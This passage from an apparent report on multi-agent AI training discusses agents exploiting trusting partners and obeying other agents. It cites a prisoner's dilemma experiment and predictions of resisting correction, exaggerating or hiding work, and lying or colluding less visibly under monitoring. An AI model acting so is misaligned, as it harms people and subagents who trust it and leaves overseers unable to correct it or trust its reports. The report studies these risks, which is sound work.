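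An agent trained to resist cheats could also learn to exploit others. If it is rewarded for its own result, it does well against cheats by giving nothing away, assuming its partner will cheat, and cheating first. It can do all this without learning to tell a cheat from an honest partner. Like the subagent that obeys every agent because it trained only with its own orchestrator, it learns a rule that fits its training partners and applies it to everyone.

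Training that seems to affect only how a model receives messages can also change the messages it sends, including lies and threats. In the scout test, a sceptical listener could only ignore a report or act on it, so its scepticism did not harm anyone else. In a marketplace, an agent that expects to be cheated can also cheat others.

### A mixed pool of opponents

Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team has tested a way to avoid training agents for only one kind of partner. VentureBeat reports that the team used reinforcement learning to train agents against a mixed pool of opponents, some of which were also learning while others followed fixed rules. This combines what this report calls co-training and training on fixed partners. Each agent had to work out from the game what kind of opponent it faced, and adapt.

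The game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting always pays more in a single round, but not necessarily over many:

| Opponent | Reward for always cooperating | Reward for always defecting |
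|---|---|---|
| Cooperates first, then copies the learner's last move | 3 per round | 5 in the first round, then 1 |
| Always cooperates | 3 per round | 5 per round |
| Always defects | 0 per round | 1 per round |

An agent that meets only the second and third kinds of opponent should always defect, because cooperation can benefit it only if some opponents respond to its behaviour.

Google researchers used a method called Predictive Policy Improvement to train agents that learned to cooperate stably. The agents did better when the researchers told them nothing about their opponents, which forced them to learn from experience during the game. Alexander Meulemans, a researcher on the team, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same effect with standard algorithms such as GRPO by varying the prompts, the weights or the policies of the other agents.

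This result supports the idea that the choice of training partners matters more than elaborate rules for coordination. It also fits the Among Us study, in which a single frozen crewmate stopped the others from settling on silence. But the prisoner's dilemma has only two moves and no messages, so an agent can judge its opponent by its past moves and never has to decide whether a message is true. The result is therefore evidence about learning to cooperate with different partners, and at most indirect evidence about communication.

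Under these payoffs, the best response to an opponent that always cooperates is to defect in every round. An agent that becomes good at recognizing its partners may therefore cooperate with those who can retaliate and exploit those who can't. Cao and colleagues saw something similar when a selfish agent used name tags to find partners it could exploit. Variety in training might not be enough to keep agents trained this way honest with trusting people, or with subagents that had learned to obey. The trainer would also have to penalize exploitation that goes unpunished in the game.

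### Between deference and exploitation

Cooperative training may teach agents to defer to other agents, and adversarial training may teach them to exploit other agents. In both cases, the company wanted the model to behave that way only towards a certain kind of agent, but the model did so more widely.

Training agents to cooperate can conflict with training them to resist interference. Suppose an agent is repairing a program when another agent tells it to stop and help with something else. A model trained to cooperate may drop its work for anyone who asks, while one trained strongly to resist interference may carry on even if the request comes from its orchestrator or the person who gave it the job. Anderson warns that pressure to resist exploitation may make agents more attached to their current goal and less willing to accept correction.

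Rewarding agents as a team removes the motive for stealing credit but allows free-riding. Rewarding each agent according to its contribution would discourage free-riding and make it clearer who deserves credit. But Anderson expects individual rewards to encourage agents to exaggerate what they have done, or to hide their work so that others can't take credit for it, which would damage the honest reporting that teams depend on.

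Adding another model to watch for bad behaviour may not solve this. Anderson argues that if lying or collusion still leads to a higher reward, training can teach agents to do it less visibly. Pressure to save tokens could also make messages between agents harder for people to follow, even if no agent is trying to hide anything. These are predictions, but s³ does put pressure on agents to save tokens. Their messages stayed readable because they only had to share a number. Agents that have to explain a plan or report a half-finished search have much more to abbreviate.
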